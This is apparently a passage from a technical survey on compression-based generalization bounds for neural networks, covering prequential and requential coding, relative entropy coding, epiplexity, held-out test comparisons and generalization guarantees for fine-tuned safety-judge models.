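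A random subspace weakens the link between file length and network size but doesn't remove it. In the width experiment above, Lotfi and colleagues widened the first layer of a convolutional network from 4 to 192 channels, which increased the network from about 4,000 to 9 million weights. Wider networks had higher compression ratios, but their compressed files were still slightly longer. The best bound came at a width of 16, where the network had about 63,000 weights and was trained on 50,000 images.

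The two-part code gives more weight to fitting the labels, so it selected a wider network. A different problem is that the bound gets worse as networks grow, even though larger networks tend to do better on new data. Lotfi and colleagues regard this as a weakness of their compression method and suggest that larger networks might be more compressible with a nonlinear method.

In one of their experiments, they fixed the number of trained coordinates d at 35,000 and trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with some of the labels corrupted. As the width increased, the bound worsened and then improved again, a pattern known as double descent that also occurs in the test error of ordinarily trained networks. They still expected the bound to get worse at larger widths.

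*Requential Coding* provides stronger evidence that the growth in description length comes from the code. It encodes the training process instead of the final weights. The files needed to reach the same loss got shorter as the number of weights in the language models grew by two orders of magnitude. A code that uses at least one bit per weight can't show this decrease.

### Describing a function approximately

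All the codes so far rebuild a network exactly or draw one from an explicit distribution. In *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks via Approximate Description Length*, Daniely and Granot (2019) instead count the bits needed to describe a function h approximately. Their encoder may use random numbers, but for every input x, the decoded function's output must equal h(x) on average, with a standard deviation of at most 1 in any direction. The approximate description length of a class of functions is the number of bits that is enough to describe every function in the class this way.

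Averaging m independent descriptions divides the standard deviation by √m and multiplies the length by m. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about 1/ε² times as many bits as a single description.

Their formula gives 120 bits for a 512 by 512 matrix whose squared entries add up to at most 1, applied to inputs of norm at most 1. With 120 bits, the error can be as large as the output. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes 12,000 bits, about 1% of the 1,048,576 bits needed to store the matrix at 4 bits per weight. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 1.2 million bits, so the code is no longer shorter than 4-bit storage when the function has to be that precise.

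These descriptions also combine well across layers. For a network whose layers all have the same width, Daniely and Granot prove that the number of examples needed for a gap of ε grows roughly like

width · R² / ε²

where R limits how far each layer's weights have moved from their starting values (the square root of the summed squared changes). The number of weights in a layer is width². If R² is much smaller than the width, the network therefore needs fewer examples than it has weights. Measuring from the starting values is essential, because randomly initialized matrices typically have R² close to the width when measured from zero.

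*Approximate Description Length, Covering Numbers, and VC Dimension* (2022) simplifies the definition by requiring a short description only on finite sets of inputs and shows that similar guarantees hold.

This approach explains how a network can need fewer examples than an exact code for its weights suggests. But the theorem omits constants and logarithmic factors, and it applies only to networks with smooth activation functions and matrices that don't stretch any input too much. It therefore doesn't give a percentage to compare with the bounds computed from files.

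### Nobody knows how much shorter the files could be

Lotfi and colleagues think it unlikely that their compression is close to the theoretical limit. Better training objectives might shorten the files further.

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that transformers have description-length objectives whose minimum is optimal for any data set, up to an additive constant, as the limits on computing resources rise. But it also finds that these objectives may be hard to optimize, so their existence doesn't give a practical way to find the shortest file.

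The kl bound sets a lower limit on the length, but this limit is weak for networks that overfit only a little. The compressed ImageNet network of Zhou and colleagues misclassified about 35% of the training images and about 40% of the validation images. With 1.2 million training images and δ = 0.05, the bound would be false for any file shorter than about 9,200 bits (1.1 KiB), while their file was 452 KiB.

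The shortest file for such a network could therefore be anywhere from about 400 times shorter than theirs to almost as long. Because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, no general procedure can determine where in that range it lies.

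## Encoding the training run instead of the weights

A file can contain the training data instead of the weights, so that a decoder with the seed and the training program can repeat the training. The data usually take up more space than the network, but the partly trained network can help compress them. The decoder can also train on different data, as long as the network learns the same things from them.

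### The prequential code

In the prequential code that Blier and Ollivier compared with the variational one, Alice and Bob both have the images and agree in advance on an architecture, a training program, a seed and a division of the labels into batches.

1. Alice sends the first few labels with a plain code, at log₂ 10 bits each.
2. Alice and Bob each train the network on those labels. They use the same seed, so they get identical networks.
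3. Alice encodes the next batch with that network, so each label takes as many bits as the network's loss on it.
4. Bob decodes the batch, both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and they go back to step 3.

At the end, Bob has all the labels and can train the final network himself. Alice has sent no weights.

If we plot the loss in bits on each new label against the number of labels sent, the code length is the area under the curve. Each loss is measured before the network trains on that label, so the code is short only if the network generalizes well from each batch to the next. The 45,300 bits for the CIFAR-10 labels average 0.91 bits per label, compared with 3.32 for a plain list, and the 4,100 bits for MNIST average 0.07.

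The early labels take many bits to encode because large networks can overfit when they have seen only a few examples. With the best CIFAR-10 network, the number of bits per label fell below that of a plain list after about 1,000 labels, but the total code length did not fall below the plain list's until 5,000 labels. Blier and Ollivier shortened the code further by switching between models during the transmission.

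A generalization bound that used these lengths would cover only fresh labels for the 60,000 MNIST training images, because Bob's decoder uses those images and they are part of the sample. With a 4,100-bit file and zero training error, the kl form would limit the error on those labels to 4.6%, far below the 11.6% that Lotfi and colleagues obtained. Putting the images in the file would add 376 million bits before compression.

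### Paying for randomness

Language models don't have this problem, because they assign probabilities to the whole text. A prequential code for the text contains all the data the decoder needs, and its average length is

H(X₀) + H(X₁) + … + KL(P\*‖P₀) + KL(P\*‖P₁) + …

where H(Xₜ) is the entropy of batch t, P\* is the distribution of the source, and Pₜ is the model just before it trains on that batch.

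The data's entropy makes this a bad code for the model. If the data are two billion fair coin tosses, the model has nothing to learn from them, but the file still takes two billion bits. Much of real text is also unpredictable, and the code has to specify exactly which word came next even if another plausible word would have been equally useful for training.

Encoding the training run can make the bound by Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues vacuous. Their penalty includes C·ln V, where C is the file length per training token in nats and V is the vocabulary size. If the run uses each token once, C is the average loss during training. When that average exceeds 1 nat, the penalty alone is larger than ln V, the loss from guessing uniformly.

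### Why subtracting the data cost gives only an estimate

A common shortcut is to subtract the number of bits the data would take if the decoder already had the final model P_T:

estimate = sum over t of [ log₂ 1/Pₜ(Xₜ) − log₂ 1/P_T(Xₜ) ]

When the loss on the training data is close to the final loss on new data, this is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the curve's final level. Blier and Ollivier interpret it as the information that the weights contain about the data. For coin tosses, which have no pattern to learn, it is close to zero.

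But the subtraction doesn't produce a file of that length, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. For Kolmogorov complexity, subtracting the complexity of the data given the model from the joint complexity of data and model gives the complexity of the model, up to small terms. In practice, though, we only have upper limits on both quantities, and the difference between two upper limits is not an upper limit.

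For example, suppose the shortest joint description takes 100 bits and the shortest description of the data given the model takes 70, which leaves 30 for the model. Codes of 105 and 95 bits give valid upper bounds on those two lengths, but their difference is only 10 bits, which is less than the model's 30.

The estimate can be negative. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 English words and then on 1,000 French words, with an average code length of 5 bits per word during training. If the French training makes the model worse at predicting English, so that the final model encodes each English word in 9 bits and each French word in 4, the estimate is 10,000 − 13,000 = −3,000 bits.

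Finzi, Qiu and colleagues also point out that a short program for the model, if one exists, might take far longer to run than the original training did. This doesn't matter for a generalization bound, which puts no limit on the decoder's running time.

### Sending a random sample cheaply

Random batches of text from the same source are usually about equally useful for training. Relative entropy coding saves bits by sending a random sample from a distribution Q without letting the sender choose the sample in advance.

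The sender and receiver share a seed and a second distribution P, which they use to generate the same numbered list of samples from P. The sender uses Q to choose an entry by a rule that makes it a random draw from Q, then sends the entry's number. *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes* (Flamich and Gündüz, 2026) compares this to spelling out a message by giving the positions of letters in a book that both people own.

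Rejection sampling is the simplest such rule. Here it is for three words, with P from a "student" model and Q from a "teacher" model:

| Word | Student P | Teacher Q | Q/P | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| dog | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| fish | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last column is a word's chance of acceptance, which is Q/P divided by its largest value, 2. The shared seed generates words from P, each with a random number between 0 and 1, and the encoder accepts the first word whose number doesn't exceed its chance of acceptance. Suppose the list begins with cat (0.62), fish (0.71) and dog (0.35). The encoder rejects cat because 0.62 is above 1/4, rejects fish because 0.71 is above 1/2, then accepts dog and sends the number 3. The decoder doesn't have Q, but it can generate the third word from the same seed and get dog.

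The chance that an entry is cat and the encoder accepts it is ½·¼ = 1/8. The chance is 1/4 for dog and 1/8 for fish. Among accepted words, the proportions of cat, dog and fish are therefore 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, exactly the teacher's probabilities.

The KL divergence is

KL(Q‖P) = ¼·log₂(½) + ½·log₂ 2 + ¼·log₂ 1 = 0.25 bits

but the number 3 takes 4 bits in the Elias delta code, and the average message takes about 2.6. Naming the word with an ordinary code built for the student would take only 1.75 bits on average. Relative entropy coding is therefore pointless for a single word.

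It becomes worthwhile for long batches. For 1,000 independent words like this one, the ordinary code takes 1,750 bits and the KL divergence is 250 bits. Rejection sampling doesn't get close to 250 bits. The largest value of Q/P is now 2^1000, so the accepted entry's number takes about 1,000 bits.

Flamich and Gündüz describe a better rule, the Poisson functional representation. It gives the entries random increasing times T₁ < T₂ < … and picks the entry with the smallest value of T·P/Q. This favours entries that come early in the list or are much more probable under Q than under P. With this rule and the Elias delta code, the average length is at most

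KL(Q‖P) + 2·log₂( 1 + KL(Q‖P) ) + 5.21 bits

which is about 271 bits for the 1,000 words.

*Minimal Random Code Learning* (2018) had already applied this kind of coding to the weights themselves. Its algorithm randomly splits the weights into blocks, encodes one block, holds it fixed, and continues training the others before encoding the next.

### Requential coding

In *Requential Coding*, published in July 2026, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues use relative entropy coding for the training data. The file describes a student model, and the encoder also has a teacher model that trains on real data. The encoder and decoder agree in advance on the student's starting weights, its training program, a seed, the batch size and the number of steps. Each step then works as follows:

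1. The current student Pₜ and the seed define a numbered list of candidate batches. The student generates these batches itself.
2. The encoder uses the teacher Qₜ to choose a candidate, so that the chosen batch is a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
3. The encoder adds the candidate's number to the file, which takes about KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ) bits.
4. The decoder generates the candidate with that number. It doesn't have to generate the earlier ones.
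5. Both train their copy of the student on this batch and get the same Pₜ₊₁.

After the last step, the decoder has the final student without ever having used the teacher or the real data. The file's length is roughly the sum of KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ) over all steps, which is approximately the area between the student's and teacher's loss curves on real data. If the data were coin tosses, the student and teacher would agree almost from the start, so the file would stay short.

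The teacher's dependence on the sample doesn't invalidate the generalization bound, because the teacher is part of the search for h, not the decoder. The student learns about the real data only through the file.

The file's length depends on the choice of teacher. Qiu and colleagues give the teacher the same architecture, settings and starting weights as the student, so the KL divergence starts at zero. To shorten the file further, they sample from a moving average of the teacher's weights, which removes noise that the student would otherwise have to follow. They also reset the teacher from time to time to a copy of the student and train it alone until it regains its previous loss. The new teacher is equally good but usually closer to the student. The reset adds no bits to the file, but it uses more real data.

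### Shorter files for larger models

Qiu and colleagues compared the codes on models with 100 million weights, each trained on 2 billion tokens. The data were individual characters from OpenWebText, pixels from CIFAR-5M, a set of greyscale images, and ordinary tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. Storing each model's weights would take 3.2 billion bits at 32 bits per weight and 400 million at 4 bits.

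On all three data sets, the prequential code was longer than 3.2 billion bits and the requential code was shorter than 400 million bits. The requential code's length per token was between a hundredth and a tenth of the prequential code's, and well below the estimate obtained by subtraction.

The margin over 4-bit storage was large for OpenWebText and CIFAR-5M but smaller for FineWeb. The comparison favors quantization in one way, by assuming that rounding to 4 bits does no harm. But Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues got their best LLaMA2 bounds with 2 bits per weight, so 4-bit storage isn't the strongest baseline.

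The larger models in these experiments needed fewer bits to reach a given loss. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several models, show the same effect. Qiu and colleagues trained ensembles of up to eight models with 77 million weights each, using one teacher and one file for the whole ensemble. As they added members, the ensemble needed fewer bits to reach the final loss of a single model, even though eight members have 615 million weights in total.

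Larger models learn more from each batch, so they need less information from the teacher. Decoding them also takes more computation, because the decoder has to repeat the training. Qiu and colleagues suggest that small models might have shorter files if larger models helped encode their training data. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that a large model is intrinsically simpler than a small one with the same loss.

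### The resulting bounds

The bound by Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues uses the lengths of these shorter files as its complexity term. It covers newly sampled next tokens that follow known contexts. For OpenWebText, with the sample fixed at 2 billion characters, the bound fell from 1.51 nats per character for a model with 1.7 million weights to 1.38 for one with 247 million. Guessing uniformly among the 96 characters gives a loss of 4.56 nats per character.

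The improvement is only 0.13 nats, but quantization would have made the result worse. At 4 bits per weight, the two largest penalties add up to 0.08 nats for the smallest model and 2.4 nats for the largest.

These numbers are not directly comparable to the earlier GPT-2 bounds, which are in bits per token. An English token averages about four characters, so 1.38 nats per character is roughly 8 bits per token. Quantized GPT-2 small had a bound of 7.61 bits per token, but on about 18 times as much text.

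When the amount of text grew with the model, at 20 characters per weight, the guaranteed gap fell to 0.26 nats at 247 million weights. Solving the bound for the file length gives less than half a bit per weight. At 4 bits per weight, the guaranteed gap would be about 1.2 nats.

Qiu and colleagues found a similar trend on FineWeb with models of up to a billion weights. The number of bits per weight fell as a power of the model size. If this continued, the guaranteed gap would approach zero for very large models. The evidence for the power law is encouraging, but it comes from a line fitted to the five largest models on each data set, so it doesn't establish whether the law holds at the size of current commercial models.

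In another experiment, a model was trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the complexity penalty rose faster, and the bound was best after about one pass through the data. A code with a fixed number of bits per weight doesn't reflect this rise in complexity, because the file is the same length after one pass as after ten.

The bound predicts that repetition gradually leads to overfitting, but the stopping point that minimizes the bound need not minimize the test loss. The requential file never gets shorter during training, so some of the rising penalty may come from information that the model no longer contains.

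### Nobody has written these files

The encoder would never finish at the batch sizes used in these experiments. Ordered random coding (Theis and Ahmed, 2021, *Algorithms for the Communication of Samples*) examines about 2^KL candidates per step. At one bit per weight and 20 tokens per weight, the KL divergence averages 0.05 bits per token. That is about 26,000 bits for a batch of 524,288 tokens, so the encoder would have to examine about 2^26,000 candidate batches.

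Splitting the batch into smaller blocks makes encoding faster but the file longer, since each block needs its own message. The formulas in *Requential Coding* give these approximate figures, where the length is an upper limit on the average:

| Tokens per block | KL per block | File length ÷ total KL | Encoding time ÷ training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 bits | 3.1 | 23 |
| 200 | 10 bits | 2.2 | 685 |
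| 400 | 20 bits | 1.7 | 699,000 |
| 524,288 | 26,214 bits | 1.001 | 10^7,891 |

The reported lengths correspond to the last row. Decoding is easy in every case and takes about as long as ordinary training.

Better programming can't remove this obstacle in general. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* proves a lower bound on the running time of any method that picks from a list of independent samples. The bound depends on the largest value of Q/P, which can be much greater than 2^KL. Flamich and Wells (2024), in *Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation*, show that for some pairs of distributions, even drawing an approximate sample takes time that grows faster than any polynomial in the logarithm of that largest value. Fast methods exist for special cases, such as sending a number with uniform noise added, but these don't include batches of text.

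Qiu and colleagues measure the code length without running the encoder. They draw each batch directly from the teacher, train the student on it and add up the KL divergences. This takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training.

The shortcut needs justification, because a student trained on these batches almost certainly has no short file under a seed fixed in advance, since the batches would be too far down the list. But an ideal encoder with a random seed would produce students and KL divergences with exactly the same probabilities as the shortcut does. The reported bound depends on the data, the student and the KL divergences but not the seed, so its chance of being false is the same whether or not anyone runs the encoder.

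### Average length and actual length

A generalization bound depends on the actual length of the file, but the sum of KL divergences limits only the average length. With an unlucky seed, the chosen candidates could have larger numbers, which take more bits to write.

Qiu and colleagues prove that a large excess is unlikely. For a FineWeb model with 100 million weights, they estimate a probability of at least 99% that the excess is below 1% of the total KL. Making the file 1% longer to allow for this excess would hardly change the bound. The excess could still be larger, with a probability of up to 1%. Adding this to the bound's own 1% failure probability lowers the confidence from 99% to 98%.

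The reported lengths also leave out the logarithmic term and the constant for each message. With half a million tokens per batch, these would add about 0.1%. The settings the decoder needs, such as the number of steps and the learning rate, take even fewer bits.

### Limits of the method

The file describes the student, so the bound doesn't apply to the teacher. If the teacher is an existing model, one has to train a student to imitate it, and only the student gets the guarantee. Quantization has a similar limitation, but anyone with the finished weights can quantize them, while requential coding requires a new training run.

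The file also keeps the bits used to teach the student facts that it later forgot. Qiu and colleagues consider removing these bits an open problem. A solution could shorten the files further, especially for long training runs.

### Epiplexity

Requential coding can also measure how much there is to learn from a data set. For this purpose, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues define epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Among all programs that assign probabilities to the data within a time limit, they take the one that minimizes

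length of the program + expected number of bits for the data given the program

The length of this program is the epiplexity of the data. The number of bits needed to encode the data using the program is their time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable within the time limit.

Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, while a string that repeats 01 has little of either. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can print it from the seed, but no fast program can predict it without the seed. Under the time limit, almost all of its information therefore counts as entropy.

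Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi, Qiu and colleagues train neural networks of different sizes and use the requential code as the program length. They also tried the estimate obtained by subtraction, which was usually several times larger but ranked the data sets similarly. The larger size makes sense because the subtraction approximates a requential code whose teacher is fully trained from the start, so the student is far from the teacher for much of the run.

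Under the same compute limit, text from OpenWebText had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then CIFAR-5M images. The images contained the most information in total, but more than 99% of it was unpredictable detail in the pixels. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why training on text transfers to more kinds of tasks than training on images. They warn that epiplexity measures only how much structure a model learns, and that this structure may not be useful for a particular task.

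## What the guarantee covers, and how it compares with a held-out test

A code-length bound applies to the network that the decoder rebuilds, and only on new data from the same distribution as the training sample. People usually want to know how the uncompressed network will perform, often on data from a different distribution.

### From the decoded network to the original

*Bound to Disagree* bounds the error of the original network by the error of a compressed network plus the rate at which the two disagree.

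If the networks disagree on k of the unlabelled examples, the bound uses the largest disagreement rate at which k or fewer disagreements would have probability at least δ. For 90 disagreements among 9,000 images and δ = 0.01, that rate is about 1.3%.

Much of the increase in the CIFAR-10 bound, from 20.15% to 35.06%, was unavoidable. The compressed network has a test error of 14.95% and the original has 5.84%, so the two must disagree on at least 9.1% of the test images. Even if the compressed network's error and the disagreement rate were known exactly, their sum would be at least 24%. A compressed network can give the original a good guarantee only if it is nearly as accurate as the original.

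The experiment used about 9,000 images to measure disagreement. With labels for those images, one could test the original network directly, and an error of 5.84% would give a bound of about 6.5%. The method is therefore worthwhile mainly when labels are expensive and unlabelled data are plentiful.

The compressed network serves as a surrogate for the original, and a surrogate can get its own guarantee in other ways. These are the resulting bounds for the original networks:

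| How the surrogate gets its guarantee | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a random subset, testing on the rest | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Short file | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Pick-To-Learn | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| PAC-Bayes bound for a random network | 4.83% | 28.13% |

Pick-To-Learn trains on a small set of examples chosen from the sample, and its complexity term depends on the size of that set. The best method, in the top row, is a held-out test of the surrogate, which has no complexity term.

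One can also train the surrogate to imitate the original on the unlabelled examples. The code length then enters the bound twice, because the surrogate depends on both data sets. For DistilBERT, a small language model that classified product reviews, a 2 KB surrogate gave a bound of 0.059 on a loss that cannot exceed 0.18. The original's loss on test data was 0.012.

The disagreement rate is useful even without a code-length bound. *Bound to Disagree* compares DistilBERT and GPT-2 with versions rounded to 4 bits per weight, which are still far too large for a useful code-length bound. With the better of two rounding methods for each model, the rounded version's error is guaranteed to be within about 2 percentage points of the original's.

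### Networks near a random subspace

Nadjahi, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks*, treat a network that lies close to a random subspace but not in it. They move its weights to the nearest point of the subspace, round the coordinates, and add a penalty for the distance moved. For a loss between 0 and C, their bound has the form

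average gap ≤ 2 · (steepness of the loss) · (average distance moved) + C·√( I / 2n )

The steepness is the most the loss can change per unit of movement in the weights. I is the mutual information between the rounded coordinates and the sample, which measures, in nats, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It can't exceed the average length of a code for the coordinates, so the last term resembles Hoeffding's bound with a code length in it.

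The weights of an ordinary network lie far from a random low-dimensional subspace. One of the MNIST networks used by Nadjahi and colleagues has N = 1,794,000 weights, and a random subspace of dimension 1,000 captures on average only 0.06% of the squared length of its weight vector. They therefore add a penalty during training that pulls the weights toward the subspace. The weights can still lie partly outside it, but the training procedure is modified.

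Their bound also limits only the average gap over samples, training runs and subspaces. An average gap of 5 points could come from one run with a gap of 50 points and nine with no gap, so the result applies to a training method and doesn't guarantee how a particular network will perform. They acknowledge that some other kinds of bounds are tighter.

### Only the sampled distribution is covered

The safety judges of Lamb and colleagues are an example of how specific "the same source" can be. A judge classifies a prompt and another model's response as safe or unsafe. Its guarantee holds for one population of prompts and one model writing the responses, with fixed settings and instructions, because changing any of these changes the distribution.

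The distribution can include attacks. Lamb and colleagues used four benchmarks, one of which, Egida, consists of attempts to trick models into giving harmful answers, with responses from ten open-weight models. The guarantee covers the mixture of responses, not each model's separately. If every model wrote a tenth of the responses, a judge with an overall error of 5% could be wrong on half of one model's responses. Lamb and colleagues removed prompts over 5,000 characters and responses over 10,000 from Egida and Aegis 2.0, so the guarantees for those two benchmarks don't cover longer texts.

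A small shift in the data can raise the error only slightly. If 3% of the deployed judge's cases come from a new source and the rest from the old one, its error can rise by at most 3 percentage points. If all the cases come from a new source, the old bound gives no information about the judge's error.

Lamb and colleagues suggest recomputing the bound on labelled examples from the new distribution. But if the judge was fixed before anyone drew those examples, they are a held-out test set, and the bound no longer has to include the file length.

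### Error bounds without independent samples

Solomonoff's theory of prediction leads to a different guarantee, which doesn't assume independent samples. Instead of choosing one predictor, the learner averages the predictions of all of them, starting with weights P(h) = 2^(−L(h)) and updating the weights by Bayes' rule after each label. The probability that this mixture gives to a whole sequence of labels is

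sum over h of P(h) · (probability that h gives to the sequence)

This is at least as large as any single term of the sum. Taking logarithms gives, for every h,

total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of h + L(h)

with losses in bits. The inequality holds for every sequence, even if the source changes halfway through. If a 3,000-bit predictor does well on a million labels, the mixture's average loss is at most 0.003 bits per label higher.

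The guarantee covers a learner that keeps receiving correct labels, not a network frozen after training. It limits the total extra loss but not the loss right after the data change, when a guarantee would be most useful for a deployed system. Suppose the learner sees 900,000 outdoor photographs of animals and then 100,000 indoor ones. Two predictors can agree on every outdoor photograph and disagree on the indoor ones, so the mixture can't shift weight toward the correct one until it receives indoor labels. Most of the 3,000 bits of extra loss may therefore come soon after the indoor photographs begin.

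A post from the AI company Goodfire derives a version of the bound for Bayesian learning on neural networks. It replaces L(h) with a volume-based code length, like the one Urdshals and colleagues use. Their code requires weights to match h's predictions only on average over the training distribution, while Goodfire's requires a match within a chosen tolerance on every input the learner might meet.

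Requiring a match everywhere can only shrink the volume and lengthen the code. The tolerance also adds a little to the loss on each prediction.

This theorem doesn't apply directly to networks trained by gradient descent, which returns one network instead of a weighted average. Goodfire also leaves open how to estimate the volume in practice and whether such a prior over weights resembles a prior over short programs.

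### What a held-out test gives

Hoeffding's inequality applies without a union bound to a network that was fixed before anyone looked at the test examples. With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, regardless of how many weights the network has.

To get the same margin from 60,000 training examples, a file could have at most 21 bits. More generally, a code-length bound on n training examples is as tight as a held-out test on

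m = n·ln(1/δ) / ( L(h)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ) )

examples with the same error rate. This holds for both the Hoeffding and the kl form. For some of the bounds described earlier, with δ = 0.05, it gives:

| Network | Training examples | File length | Equivalent held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random subspace | 60,000 | 3,113 bits | 83 |
| CIFAR-10, random subspace | 50,000 | 9,830 bits | 22 |
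| LLaMA2-7B at 2 bits per weight | 1.2 trillion tokens | 14 billion bits | 370 tokens |
| Smallest safety judge update, on Egida | 792 | 107 bits | 31 |

A held-out test on 83 labelled digits gives a bound as tight as the compression bound for MNIST, and it can be applied to the uncompressed network.

The code-length bound covers every network at once, so people can compare any number of them on the same sample. A test set loses some of its value each time someone uses it to choose a network, but the loss is modest if they account for each use. Picking the best of 1,000 networks on 10,000 test examples raises the margin of error from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points, provided all 1,000 were fixed before the test.

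The other practical advantage is that training can use every label. This matters most when labels are scarce, which is the situation Lamb and colleagues had in mind.

### Safety judges certified on their own training data

Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned five safety judges with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, two from Meta's Llama Guard 3 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen3Guard family. Their shared-scale method, LoRA-GT, which cut an update from 576 bits to 80, trains one, two or four numbers per layer. They computed each bound on the same examples they used for training.

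The ranges below cover the five judges, and the errors are on separate test data:

| Benchmark | Training examples | Bound, LoRA-GT | Test error, LoRA-GT | Test error, plain LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36–40% | 14–20% | 9–11% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 26–31% | 13–20% | 8–12% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 18–32% | 14–28% | 11–12% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 17–23% | 16–21% | 14–15% |

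These bounds are tight by the standards of the field, especially on BeaverTails, where every bound is within 2 points of the test error. Their complexity term includes only the update, and they assume the original judges are independent of the benchmarks.

On the small benchmarks, a held-out test gives a tighter bound. For the 8-billion-weight Llama Guard on Egida, the code-length bound on the error is 38.2%. The model's error on Lamb and colleagues' 196 test examples was 14.3%. Applying the kl form for a single fixed network to that result gives a bound of 21%, using a quarter as many examples as the code-length bound.

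That comparison gives the held-out test extra data. Lamb and colleagues made a fairer one by taking the held-out examples from the training set, which left the judge fewer to learn from. When they held out very little, the code-length bound was tighter, by up to 27 points on Egida. The held-out bound became tighter once they held out about 10% of the examples on Egida (79 examples) and OpenAI Moderation (134 examples), and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within 3 points of each other. A judge can thus be certified without held-out data, but on three of the four benchmarks, holding out a modest share of the labels gave a better guarantee.

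Choosing a judge by its bound can also give a less accurate judge than choosing by held-out error. Among nine LoRA-GT configurations of the smaller Llama Guard on Egida, the one with the best bound had a test error of 20.4%, compared with 16.8% for the one with the lowest held-out error, even though the latter was trained on 10% fewer examples. Averaged over all four benchmarks, the test errors were closer, at 21.7% and 20.9%.

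Lamb and colleagues also bound the Brier score, the average squared difference between the judge's predicted probability and the correct label, counted as 0 or 1. The score matters when an operator blocks responses above some probability threshold. A judge that always answers 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. The five Egida bounds are higher than that, from 0.31 to 0.34, so by that standard they are vacuous, although Lamb and colleagues describe them as non-vacuous. The BeaverTails bounds are lower than 0.25, from 0.13 to 0.16.

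They argue that their bounds also offer insight that a held-out test can't, because the bounds track the complexity of the update more closely than the size of the judge. Ranking five fine-tuning methods by file length gave the same order as ranking them by bound in 39 of 40 cases. This mostly follows from the formula, which contains the file length but not the size of the original judge. To support a claim about generalization itself, they would have to show that longer files go with larger measured generalization gaps.

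### Does compressibility explain generalization?

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) raised the best-known objection to this family of bounds in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. A uniform convergence bound limits the generalization gap for all hypotheses in a set at once. They argued that such a bound can be nearly vacuous for a learner that generalizes well, even if the set contains only hypotheses the learner would produce.

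In an example of the kind they used, each data point has one useful coordinate, equal to +0.1 or −0.1 depending on its label, and a million coordinates of random noise whose squares sum to about 4. A linear classifier's weight vector is the sum of 100 training points, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. On a new point, the useful coordinate contributes 1 toward the correct answer and the noise contributes about ±0.04, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

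Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set gives another sample that is exactly as likely as the original. On each point, the useful coordinate still contributes 1, but the reversed noise contributes about −4. The classifier therefore gets every point wrong. Its true error is close to zero, so its gap on this sample is about 100 percentage points.

Code-length bounds give each hypothesis its own margin, determined by P(h), but this common reply doesn't solve the problem by itself. The two-sided version of Hoeffding's bound, which needs one extra bit, must hold for at least 95% of the reversed samples. This requires the typical classifier's margin to be about 100 percentage points, so any code fixed in advance must use at least 283 bits to describe that classifier. With 100 examples, a description that long makes Hoeffding's bound vacuous.

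The solution is to first bound the error of a simpler classifier, made by deleting the noise weights. Only one coordinate and its sign remain, which take 21 bits to specify. This classifier makes no training errors, and the kl form limits its error to 16%. It also almost never disagrees with the original. If the two agree on 1,000 unlabelled points, the method in *Bound to Disagree* gives the original a bound of about 16.4%, at 90% confidence overall. The objection is therefore correct about the trained weights, but we can still bound the original network's error through a simpler one that makes nearly the same predictions.

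Wilson makes the broader case for priors, arguing that a learner flexible enough to fit anything can still generalize if it prefers simple solutions among those that fit. His example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. It can fit pure noise, but when the data points lie on a straight line, it fits that line. In his experiments, a degree-15 polynomial with this penalty did as well as or better than both an unpenalized one and a quadratic, whatever the sample size.

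This explains why a network that can memorize random labels may still generalize well. There is weaker evidence that code-length bounds explain the performance of real networks. Wilson cites a 16.6% bound on CIFAR-10 to show how tight these bounds can be, but Lotfi and colleagues computed it with a data-dependent prior, and they reject bounds that use such priors as explanations. Wilson also writes that larger models take less memory to store after training. When the weights themselves are encoded, larger models have mostly taken more memory, but results with the requential code support a version of the claim for models that reach the same loss.

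Simple data can explain why a short file exists. Suppose a short program produced the labels and some network with a c-bit file computes the same function. The shortest file that fits all n labels then has at most c bits, and the kl bound limits its error to about

( c·ln 2 + ln 1/δ ) / n

For c = 2,000, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 2.3%. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2024) proves a theorem of this type for labels generated by programs in a simple language, such as a program that recognizes prime numbers. But the theorem applies to the shortest network that fits the data, and nobody has shown that gradient descent finds that network or one nearly as short.

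Some experiments also link a shorter description to a smaller gap. Nadjahi and colleagues trained logistic regression in random subspaces and found that lowering the dimension reduced the gap but raised the test error, because the classifier fitted the data less well.

The converse is false, since a network with a long file can generalize well. Lamb and colleagues found that plain LoRA had files of 0.8 to 28 million bits on BeaverTails and a vacuous bound in every case, yet it had the lowest test error for all five judges on all four benchmarks. They reported the LoRA configuration with the lowest test error, which slightly favours LoRA. A low test error doesn't prove that the generalization gap is small, but users of a judge care about the test error.

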